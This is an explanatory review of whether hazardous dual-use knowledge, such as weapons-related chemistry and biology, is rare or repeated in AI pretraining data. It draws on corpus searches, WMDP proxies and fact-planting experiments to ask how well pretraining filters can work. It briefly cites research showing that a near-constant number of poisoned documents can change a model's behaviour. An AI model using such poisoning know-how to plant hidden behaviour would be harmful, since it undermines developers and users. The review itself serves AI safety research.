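# Is hazardous knowledge concentrated in rare documents or repeated across AI training data?

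## What it means for hazardous knowledge to be rare or repeated

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text taken mostly from the web that usually holds hundreds of millions of documents or more. Some of that text contains dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. For example, virology that helps people make vaccines could also help someone start an epidemic. Some developers therefore run a pretraining filter, a procedure that finds and removes unwanted text before training.

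How well such a filter can work depends on where the knowledge appears. If it is confined to a few specialist documents, a filter can remove those and leave the rest of science in place. If it appears repeatedly in textbooks, reviews and news reports, in pieces and in different words, a filter has to remove much more. People who argue about this often mean different things by "rare", and separating those meanings resolves some of the disagreement.

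### How a model picks up a fact

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each training step, it receives a batch of passages and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product of these adjustments, one exposure at a time. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a statement of a given fact.

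Chang, Park and colleagues watched this happen in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They took half-trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate states are public, and slipped passages about invented people and places into the training stream. In the main version each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. After every exposure the probability of the right answer jumped, and then it sank again while the model read other things. The researchers measured what was left of the gain like this, where ℓ is the log probability of the correct words:

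retained share after t steps = (ℓ at t steps after the last peak − ℓ before any exposure) ÷ (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before any exposure)

The share starts at 1 and falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. At 0, the model has lost everything it gained. Knowledge of a fact therefore builds up only if the next exposure arrives before the previous gain is gone. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason why models do badly on the long tail, the very many facts that each appear in only a few documents.

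Later work also links frequency to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the chance that OLMo recalls it correctly, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. However, *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears, or the names a text uses for its subject, may also matter. Model size matters too. In the experiment with invented facts, a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. The threshold below which a fact is too rare to learn is therefore not fixed, and it probably falls as models grow.

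### Why researchers study stand-ins

Nobody can responsibly publish a list of the most dangerous facts and then ask which models know them. Researchers measure proxy knowledge instead, which is safer knowledge close to the hazardous kind. The usual yardstick is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, which was the count at first release.)

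The question writers targeted precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, meaning what a person would have to learn first, what is just on the safe side of a sensitive topic, and single parts of a larger whole. Experts flagged questions that seemed sensitive in themselves, and the makers removed these from the public set but kept 122 of the biology ones as a private set. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the private set as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge from it. This gives some reason to think the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, but the evidence comes from one small model and 122 private questions.

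Searching for the proxy knowledge will tend to make hazardous knowledge look more widespread than it is. The proxy's makers chose biology topics that they thought were unlikely to add much risk if disclosed openly, and such material is probably more common on the web than the material they held back.

Other experiments move further from the hazard by choosing a harmless target domain, which is the subject they try to keep a model from learning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous capability. *DETER* (2026) also uses medicine, with models of up to about a billion parameters, and warns that its results do not establish the same for genuinely hazardous capabilities. Medicine is also a huge subject that appears across much of the web. Experiments on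 it can show whether filtering works as a technique, but they are a poor guide to how thinly a narrow specialism is spread.

### Three measures and four kinds of content

"How much of this is in the corpus?" can mean at least three things.

One measure is the subject's share of the corpus, such as the percentage of all documents or tokens that concern virology. That number depends heavily on how broadly the subject is defined. Another is the document count, meaning how many documents in the corpus bear on a given fact or topic. For a single fact, this is closest to what Chang and colleagues varied. Researchers mostly estimate the count indirectly, and *LMEnt* lists the usual substitutes as documents that mention the relevant things, terms that occur together, and short runs of words. These substitutes can overcount because a document can name both a lens and a repairer without recording who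 repaired what.

The remaining measure is the share of tokens within a document that carry the knowledge. One of Rathi and Radford's sample passages is about a water-saving indoor farm but turns, for one sentence, to foodborne illness. A filter that works on whole documents must keep or drop the whole passage. Rathi and Radford also describe GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that sometimes contained a few words of French. The French was a tiny part of any one page, but people could still get basic French out of the model.

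The number of documents containing a fact can also differ from the number of times a model is trained on it. Developers often finish training with a stage that repeats high-quality or specialist text more often than the web does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained with biology text filtered out, used such a stage. A model may be trained on a fact from three documents many more than three times if those documents are among the repeated text.

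Documents also differ in whether they contain a mention, a fact or a procedure. A travel guide that says volunteers restored an old lighthouse lens contains a mention. A sentence saying that putty holds the lens's prisms in their frame states a fact. A manual that explains step by step how to remove and reseat a prism contains a procedure. All three differ from a working capability, which is being able to get a real lens repaired, including when the putty won't set and a prism is chipped. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score on their benchmark is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon would need. Conversely, Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve a capability without containing any of the knowledge a filter looks for.

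### Three facts about lighthouse lenses

Suppose a corpus has 300 million documents, of which 150,000 have something to do with lighthouses. That is 0.05 per cent. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Three of these documents give the putty recipe that one workshop used in the 1890s. Another 30,000 describe the big lenses as glass prisms in a brass frame. No document states that rock-hard cement is a bad choice for holding the prisms because it will crack or work loose as the seasons change. But a reader can work that out from two common facts, that the frame is brass and that brass expands more than glass when both get warm.

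The subject's share is 0.05 per cent in every case, but the document counts differ greatly. If the model reads the corpus once, in random order, the brass frame will appear about once every 10,000 documents and the recipe about once every 100 million. Chang and colleagues' invented facts appeared roughly once every 200,000 passages (100 steps of 2,048 passages each). Passages and documents are not the same size, so the comparison is loose, but the recipe appears hundreds of times less often than those facts did and the brass frame about twenty times more often. A model of that kind would very likely learn the frame but miss the recipe.

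It is harder to predict whether a model can work out a fact that no document states. Chang and colleagues tested whether their models could combine several sentences of a planted passage, and exposure to the passage helped less with this than with recalling its exact wording or a paraphrase. Those models were small and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model that reasons at length has another chance to combine the separate facts, and counting documents can't show whether it will succeed.

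A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches (a model's "factual recall" is something different, its memory for facts), and its precision is the share of the removed text that was in fact unwanted. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the documents mentioning the brass frame leaves 3,000 of them, so the model still meets the fact about once every 100,000 documents and probably still learns it. A filter that catches only two of the three recipe documents leaves a single exposure. Missing a given share of the documents therefore matters less when a fact is rare, but removing a rare fact can require very low precision. If the only way to catch the three recipe documents is to remove everything on lighthouses, 149,997 of the 150,000 removed documents are harmless.

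### Copies and paraphrases

Developers already remove a lot of repetition from training data, for reasons that have little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate sequences to limit how much the model memorises. Removing these sequences mostly doesn't make repeated facts rare, because the tools compare wording.

Exact deduplication methods look for identical documents or identical stretches of text (*FOLD*, 2026). Fuzzy methods split each document into short overlapping runs of words and compare documents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Identical texts score 1. The sentences "The keeper reset each prism in fresh putty every autumn" and "Once a year, before winter, the man in charge bedded the glass anew" report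 the same practice but share no run of three words, so they score 0 and deduplication keeps both.

The model also still learns from the copy that deduplication keeps. When Chang and colleagues repeated a passage word for word, the model gained more at first than it did from ten paraphrases, but it forgot faster and finished the run at about the same level. *Merlin* (2026), summarising a 2024 study of memorisation, reports that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. Deduplication would therefore reduce the 30,000 statements about brass frames somewhat, by removing reposts, and the model would learn from the rest as before.

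### What each answer predicts

If hazardous knowledge is concentrated in a few documents, removing them should lower a model's score on that knowledge and leave neighbouring subjects nearly untouched. The hard part would be finding them. The removal should also last, which matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A user can put knowledge back into such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good text for this may become an attacker's main obstacle, and that obstacle would be greater if the text is rare to begin with.

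If the knowledge is repeated, narrow removal should have almost no effect until the filter has caught nearly every statement of it, and by then the filter will also have removed useful science. If the knowledge can be derived from other facts, removing every explicit statement of it is not enough. The filter would also have to remove one of the premises, which in the lighthouse example would mean cutting the expansion of metals out of texts on bridges, engines and plumbing.

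Some of the know-how may never have been written down. People who restore lenses, for example, learn how firm the putty should feel by handling lenses. Such knowledge isn't in the training data to begin with, so a model might lack a capability for reasons unrelated to filtering. It is unclear how much hazardous knowledge is of this kind. Li and colleagues say their biology questions cover some types of tacit knowledge, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which implies that at least part of it has been written down. They also respond to the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck, saying that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it.

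Published opinion is divided. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents". They suggest this to explain why filtering worked for their biology proxy, while other groups that filtered toxic text did not get reliably safer models. They regard toxicity as a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but their result doesn't establish it. Their stricter filter deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, dropping 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents, and a cut that large could succeed whether the knowledge was in a few hundred documents or several million.

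*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that unwanted content often sits inside benign documents and that many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses, so developers must either let some dangerous text through or discard useful text. It adds that larger models learn more from less data, which makes each dangerous passage that a filter misses more serious.

These positions are less opposed than they look, because O'Brien and colleagues are discussing how many documents contain a piece of knowledge, while Shilov and colleagues are mostly discussing what else those documents contain. If a fact appeared in only three papers, each otherwise ordinary and useful, both groups would be right about it. Their positions conflict over knowledge that ordinary science repeatedly states or implies, and how much hazardous knowledge is of this kind needs to be measured.

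## What searches of open training corpora have counted

The most direct way to learn how often a subject appears in training data is to search the data, which outsiders can do only when the developer publishes it. The 15.2 trillion tokens of training data for Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, are public. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of those tokens. The index lists where each word occurs, so a search doesn't have to go through the whole text.

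One search of an open training corpus covered 17 chemical terms, chosen for their connection with weapons, in eight languages. English gave about 2.96 million hits, and the other seven languages gave about 1.5 million between them, ranging from 40,000 to 580,000 each. The main English part of the corpus has about 5.3 billion documents, judging by how fast and how long the indexing ran. Even if every English hit were in a separate document, the hits would appear in about one document in 1,800.

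Some hits may not be separate documents. The table's caption and the text beside it describe documents that contain at least one of the terms, but the methods section describes raw occurrences, which would count a safety manual fifty times if it named the same substance fifty times. The search software, Elasticsearch, normally counts matching documents for each query, so the researchers most likely counted the documents for each term and added the counts together. A page naming four of the substances would then count four times.

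Most of the hits were for common, widely known compounds. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues think that most mentions of these have nothing to do with making weapons. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement, since they don't report reading and sorting the hits. Terms unambiguously linked to weapons were much rarer. They also appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, so an English-only filter would miss some of this text.

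### Why mentions are a poor count of instructions

A search for a substance's name finds passing mentions and factual descriptions as well as instructions. Even an unambiguous name appears in treaties, court reports, military histories and first-aid advice. The 2.96 million hits therefore overstate, probably by a great deal, how many English documents both name one of these substances and explain how to misuse it.

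The same search can also miss instructions, so a corpus may contain more instructions than the search finds hits. A passage may use another name for a substance, or name it once on an earlier page and then call it "the mixture". In the lighthouse example, a search for "putty" or "prism" finds the sentence about the keeper but not the one about the man who bedded the glass anew.

Looser matching doesn't solve this. Three of the same researchers had already indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus of cleaned web pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes the project. They searched this text for slurs, and samples of a related English corpus for slurs, obscenities and misinformation, but did not look for technical hazards.

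In the small Swiss German part of the corpus, exact-word searches averaged about 15 hits per query, and searches that allowed small spelling differences averaged about 520. The second kind of search compares letters, so it also matches misspellings and unrelated words that look similar, but it still misses paraphrases. For the three larger languages, the averages range from about 4,500 to 9,400 hits per query. These are probably too low, because Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 hits by default.

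A page can contain a misinformation phrase without endorsing it. In the English results for one such phrase, a false claim about vaccines and autism, several of the top pages rejected the claim, including one that put it as a question and answered "No".

### Sorting pages by type of harm

Other researchers classify whole pages, which at least takes context into account. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw web pages, and from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora made by cleaning Common Crawl. They used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to label each page in five categories of harm. "Toxic" pages promote or enable the harm, and "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, as a news report or academic article would.

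| Source | Toxic, all categories | Topical, all categories | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

None of the categories covers weapons of mass harm. The nearest is illegal activities, where smuggling and hacking made up 80 per cent of the toxic content. The scheme also sorts pages by intent, not by what a reader could learn from them. An ethical-hacking tutorial counts as topical, and a technical paper written without harmful intent would count as topical or safe no matter how much hazardous information it contained. The percentages therefore don't measure how common dangerous knowledge is.

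The topical share is twice as high in C4 as in the raw crawl, and three times as high in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality filters, which remove shopping pages and keep more news, health and law. Cleaning a corpus for quality therefore tends to raise the share of serious writing about dangerous subjects, even when the developer doesn't intend it.

The model's precision on toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall 0.79, measured against 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. The researchers had deliberately included many harmful and borderline pages in that set. Harmless pages are far more common on the web at large, so even a low false-positive rate there can produce more false positives than correct detections.

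In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They also proposed that every new dataset come with a "data safety report card" giving the distribution of these scores and the frequency of listed harmful phrases. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, an open corpus. It gave 4.7 per cent of documents a score of 3 or more, which they treated as harmful, and 1.0 per cent a score of 5.

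They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reread 975 of the documents with the top score. It agreed with that score for 2.7 per cent of them and judged 61 per cent benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and spam. If the stronger model is right, documents that the classifier correctly scored as severe make up about one in 3,700 of the corpus, compared with the one in 100 suggested by the raw scores. The check covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

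Minder and colleagues could accept flagging harmless pages because they were adding short comments to the flagged documents, and a comment on a harmless page does little damage. A developer who deletes flagged documents would lose a lot of harmless text. The share flagged also depends heavily on the developer's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter biology filter removed a larger share of documents than this classifier flagged for all kinds of harm combined.

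### Looking for usable detail

The test that comes closest to counting instructions was a by-product of *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which studied whether a model gives more harmful answers when given relevant documents. For that study, Indira Saravanan and Fraser searched Wikipedia for documents with misusable detail.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified articles by whether each one held "specific, concrete information that could meaningfully help someone cause harm". An article passed if it explained in operational detail how a technique works, but not if it merely discussed a dangerous topic. The model was instructed to answer no when in doubt. For each article that passed, it also generated questions answerable from the text.

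The result was 987 questions in 20 subcategories of harm. Of these, 395 concern indiscriminate weapons, but only 8 of the 395 concern biological ones. Biological detail may be rare, but the 8 questions don't establish that. The researchers chose which Wikipedia categories to search, one article could yield several questions, and they don't report how many articles the model screened, so no rate can be calculated from their figures for any subject.

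An article can pass the test without fully answering the question. The researchers first dropped the questions whose article failed to answer them. Of the 346 questions used in the experiments, a second model judged that the article answered 200 fully and 146 only in part.

Even so, this is evidence against the strongest version of the "few rare documents" view, because some usable detail on some kinds of harm appears in a general reference work that people copy across the web and developers routinely train on. The evidence is weaker for mass harm, since many of the questions concern fraud, assault and other ordinary crimes, and the researchers don't claim that an article is enough to carry out a harmful act.

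Specialist collections have the reverse problem, because much of what they contain is not hazardous. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports on a sample of 5,000 documents from a biology corpus that accompanies WMDP and serves as an example of what a model should forget. Only 40.5 per cent of the sentences scored above a fairly low hazard threshold, even though people had gathered the text for its closeness to the hazard. In the corresponding cybersecurity corpus, many documents hold three meaningful sentences or fewer among a website's menus and buttons, according to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), so a document count gives such a page the same weight as a complete manual.

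### From the corpus to the model

Text on the web may never reach a corpus, so finding something with a web search doesn't prove that a model trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks pages of computer-generated nonsense that some websites serve to trap the programs that collect training data. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in two of its crawls, and a scan of the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one. Cleaning should remove nonsense, so well-written technical text probably survives much more often.

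Document counts can also differ greatly from exposures. When Altemir Mariñas and colleagues removed identical documents from one European part of the Apertus data, about 68 per cent were copies, because the makers of that dataset had deliberately repeated good pages. Each document left in that part of the index therefore represents about three in the data. The index also overstates some exposures, because it includes text that the training runs only sampled.

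A model can be trained on a fact without being able to recall it. Before asking the harmful questions, Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmless ones based on Wikipedia. The models got 4 to 10 per cent right without the relevant article and 82 to 92 per cent with it. They had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia, and nothing in the questions called for a refusal. Larger models would presumably do better, but measuring how recall depends on document counts requires testing the models, not just searching the corpus.

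These counts all come from corpora that anyone can inspect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release their filtering scripts. For ten of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude, they found no mention of a filtering strategy. If a closed corpus includes large collections of licensed books or journals, its technical content could be quite different from FineWeb's. Few searches cover languages other than English, and those that do often look for something other than hazardous knowledge. For example, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examines text typical of spam, pornography and gambling.

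### The count that nobody seems to have published

The most direct evidence on the dispute would be a count of the documents that contain each of many hazardous facts, or each of many proxy facts. No public study appears to provide such counts. The method exists for harmless knowledge. *NanoKnow* (2026) links ordinary questions to documents in a model's pretraining corpus, and cites earlier work that counted the documents containing the terms of a question and its answer.

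Indexing the Apertus data took less than 0.1 per cent of the computing power used to train the models, so computing power is not the obstacle. The harder part is writing down the facts, which creates a dangerous list, and then checking whether each matching document states the fact or only mentions the subject. A developer or a government institute could do this privately and publish only the distribution, such as the share of facts that appear in fewer than ten documents.

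## Experiments that plant facts in training data

Even if a developer knew exactly how many documents state a fact, they would still need to know how many are enough for a model to learn it. This is hard to determine from natural text because nobody knows exactly how often the fact appeared in training, and well-known facts may also be easier to guess. Researchers avoid these problems by inventing facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 for *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, including "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." Researchers insert such statements into the training data a known number of times, train a model and then ask it questions. The answers appear nowhere else in the data, so any gain over an unexposed model comes from the planted text.

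Chang and colleagues planted facts in the training data of half-trained models. Most later experiments train models from scratch, which is expensive, so the models are small.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on invented biographies. A program picked each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so the researchers could calculate how much information a biography held. They measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits, and a person's details total about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

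They then divided the information each model had learned by its number of parameters. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. Later estimates are somewhat higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range as 2 to 4.

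At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to be the only reason a large model misses a rare fact.

These capacities come from models trained only on the biographies to be learned, but how much a model stores after a given number of exposures also depends on the other text in its training data. When seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each too rare to learn, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful material after 100 exposures. When the filler instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much as they did without filler.

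Putting a marker at the start of every useful biography, like a site's name on a web page, cut the 20-fold loss to about twofold. A fact on a few pages of a recognisably informative site may therefore be easier to learn than the same fact on the same number of anonymous pages, though nobody seems to have tested this for hazardous subjects.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Gaber and colleagues came closer to ordinary training. For each invented fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents per language, such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, and mixed them into web text. They tested models of 360 million parameters with four-choice questions. In English, accuracy rose from 34 per cent with no exposures to about 96 per cent. It rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

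How often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data matters more than the raw number of copies, so a few hundred documents is not a fixed requirement for learning a fact. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered less of the inserted material on nearly every test.

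The 360-million-parameter models were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures is one every 24 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Apertus data, a fact would have to appear about 625,000 times to match that rate.

Large models need far fewer exposures than that. After training on 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues' larger model could fill in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. On some sets of test questions, accuracy rose after a single copy.

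The order of training data also matters. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was memorized more strongly than text spread throughout. If developers repeat specialist documents in a final stage, as O'Brien and colleagues did, those documents will probably affect the model more than the same number spread throughout training.

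### Exposures in another language

Gaber and colleagues also trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic. They divided the invented facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. Then they fitted this equation, and the same one with the languages swapped:

accuracy in Arabic = constant + (gain per Arabic exposure × Arabic exposures) + (gain per English exposure × English exposures)

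Dividing the second gain by the first gives the value of an English exposure relative to an Arabic one when the questions are in Arabic. Averaged over both directions, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9 per cent of one in the language of the question, so it took about 110 exposures in the other language to match one in the question's language. The value was 1.9 per cent for English and Russian, and 5.9 per cent, or about 17 exposures to one, for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters.

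These values are rough. The equation fits a straight line to a learning curve that flattens out, and in at least one case the researchers couldn't distinguish the transfer from zero. A curved fit gave even lower values, but the researchers trust it less because its terms are harder to separate.

To find out why knowledge transferred poorly between languages, the researchers made two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens. Knowledge still didn't cross from one copy to the other, even in the larger model, so separate tokens are enough to explain the poor transfer without differences in grammar or culture. When the researchers replaced the Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents but kept the Arabic word order, the value of a foreign exposure in the smaller model rose from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent.

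This is a reason to count hits separately for each language rather than as a single total. Even if every hit in the search of the Apertus data stated a fact, adding the English hits to those in the other seven languages would overstate what a model can draw on in any one language. A developer who filters only English text might also leave a model with knowledge that a test in English would not detect.

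The separation may be weaker for technical text. Gaber and colleagues wrote the invented names in each language's own script, so the names shared no tokens, whereas chemical formulas and the Latin names of species look the same in many languages. But sharing only part of the vocabulary helped little in their experiments. They didn't test pairs such as English and French, which share an alphabet and many words.

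### A threshold in mixed training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how a model learns a set of facts mixed with web text. They invented 320,000 people, each with five details, and mixed their biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They varied the biographies' share of the training tokens while keeping the total at 32 billion. They then tested whether a model with 70 million parameters could complete sentences about each person.

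| Biographies' share of tokens | Details recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4 per cent, so the model had learned essentially nothing at a share of 20 per cent. The jump was sharper with a 410-million-parameter model and a set of 1.28 million people. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30 per cent and reached about 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent.

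Accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers kept the share at 20 per cent and trained the smaller model 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

Differences in how often the facts appeared may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that learning levels off near 1,000 exposures. Gu and colleagues' biographies appeared about once every 170 million tokens, while 1,000 exposures in 7.2 billion tokens is one every 7 million. Their model was also about five times smaller. Below the threshold, each exposure apparently has too little effect before the model trains on other text.

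Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as a container of limited size. Training reduces the model's average prediction error (its "loss"), so an ideal learner fills the space with whatever reduces the error most:

1. Suppose a fact accounts for a fraction f of everything the model has to predict. Each bit of space spent on the fact then lowers the average error by f.
2. The same bit could go towards predicting web text better. The error on web text falls as a power of the model's capacity M, in proportion to 1/M^α, so each additional bit helps less than the one before. Its benefit is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).
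3. The model stores the fact only if f is larger than that benefit. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

The biographies are all equally common, so they cross the threshold at about the same time, and the model goes from learning almost none of them to learning most.

Removing some facts from training data can increase the number a model learns. When facts about 1.28 million people made up 20 per cent of the training data, the model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them. When the researchers kept only half the people and left the share unchanged, each remaining person appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. Similarly, if a developer filters out half the documents on a subject but repeats the others to keep the subject's share constant, the remaining facts could become easier to learn. Replacing the removed documents with unrelated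 text would avoid that.

### Larger models learn rarer facts

To measure how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues planted biographies at a wide range of frequencies and recorded the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. This threshold was proportional to 1/M^1.152, where M is now the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower. The theory had predicted an exponent of about 1.28.

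Suppose 30 documents in the lighthouse corpus state which workshop made a certain lens, and a model with 1 billion parameters needs 400 such documents to learn this fact (both numbers are invented). By the formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 28, so it would learn the fact even though the smaller model would not. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives two documents. That estimate is hard to believe because the theory assumes that the model has finished learning, and two exposures may be too few for that at any model size.

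Whether a fact is too rare to matter therefore depends on the model. A developer who finds that a small model learned nothing about a hazardous subject from a corpus can't assume that the corpus is safe for a large one. The relevant facts may appear too rarely for the small model to learn but often enough for the large one. Gu and colleagues give a similar warning about using small models to choose training data.

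Developers often enlarge the corpus along with the model. If both grow tenfold and the number of documents stating the fact stays the same, the fact becomes ten times rarer but the threshold falls 14-fold. The number of documents needed would then drop by only about 30 per cent. If only the corpus grows, the number needed rises in proportion. These estimates are extrapolated from small models, and I would rely on them only for the direction of the effect.

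Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found the same pattern with a different experiment. They planted two artificial tasks, comparing and adding arbitrary symbols, in the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. In a small model, adjustments from common material overwrote what the model had learned from one example before the next arrived, which resembles the forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw. Spacing also mattered, since one example in every batch worked better than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the total was the same.

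Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of malicious documents can also change a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus. Such behaviour differs from knowledge because all the planted documents can teach the same simple response, and ordinary text probably contains little that competes with it. A technical subject consists of many separate facts, and the model needs exposures to each.

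### How far the results apply to hazardous knowledge

The models in these experiments are far smaller than today's leading ones. Gu and colleagues mostly used models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with some checks on models of up to 6.9 billion. The effect has the same direction in all the experiments, but none of them gives a document count that a developer could use as a safe limit for a large model.

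The planted facts are also unusually simple, each a name with a detail or two attached, and all the facts in a set are about equally hard. A real subject mixes easy and hard facts, and Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible there, even if each fact has its own threshold. A model's WMDP score could then rise smoothly with its size while individual facts switch from unknown to known. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that with natural text, adding relevant documents doesn't guarantee that a model learns a fact, and removing them doesn't always prevent it.

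Test scores can overstate or understate what a model knows. *FictionalQA* (2025), which used realistic documents about invented events, found signs that a model may rely on the general character of the fictional text instead of the individual facts, which would inflate its score. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models store facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but have more trouble recalling them. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a large model never learned the fact.

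The biggest gap in these experiments is that none planted a long practical procedure in pieces across many documents, with some steps missing and others that depend on judgement. Gu and colleagues planted two simple procedures, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers, and both showed a threshold. The models solved problems they had never seen, so they had learned the method and not just the answers. But every example demonstrated the whole method in a few exact steps.

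## Matching what models recall to the documents they read

Experiments with planted facts give clear results, but only for simple statements in small models. To test whether repetition matters as much in natural text, researchers take questions with known answers, count the training documents relevant to each one, and compare those counts with the model's accuracy. They can do this with existing models, including very large ones. But natural facts differ in many ways besides how often they appear, which makes the effect of repetition harder to isolate.

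### Sorting questions by document count

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) established the method for this line of research in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took trivia questions and identified the main person, place or thing (the "entity") in each question and in its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, the entities are Dante and Florence. Software recorded which of these entities appeared in each document across 2.1 terabytes of training text, and a document counted as relevant to a question if it named both. The researchers then grouped the questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and calculated a model's accuracy in each group.

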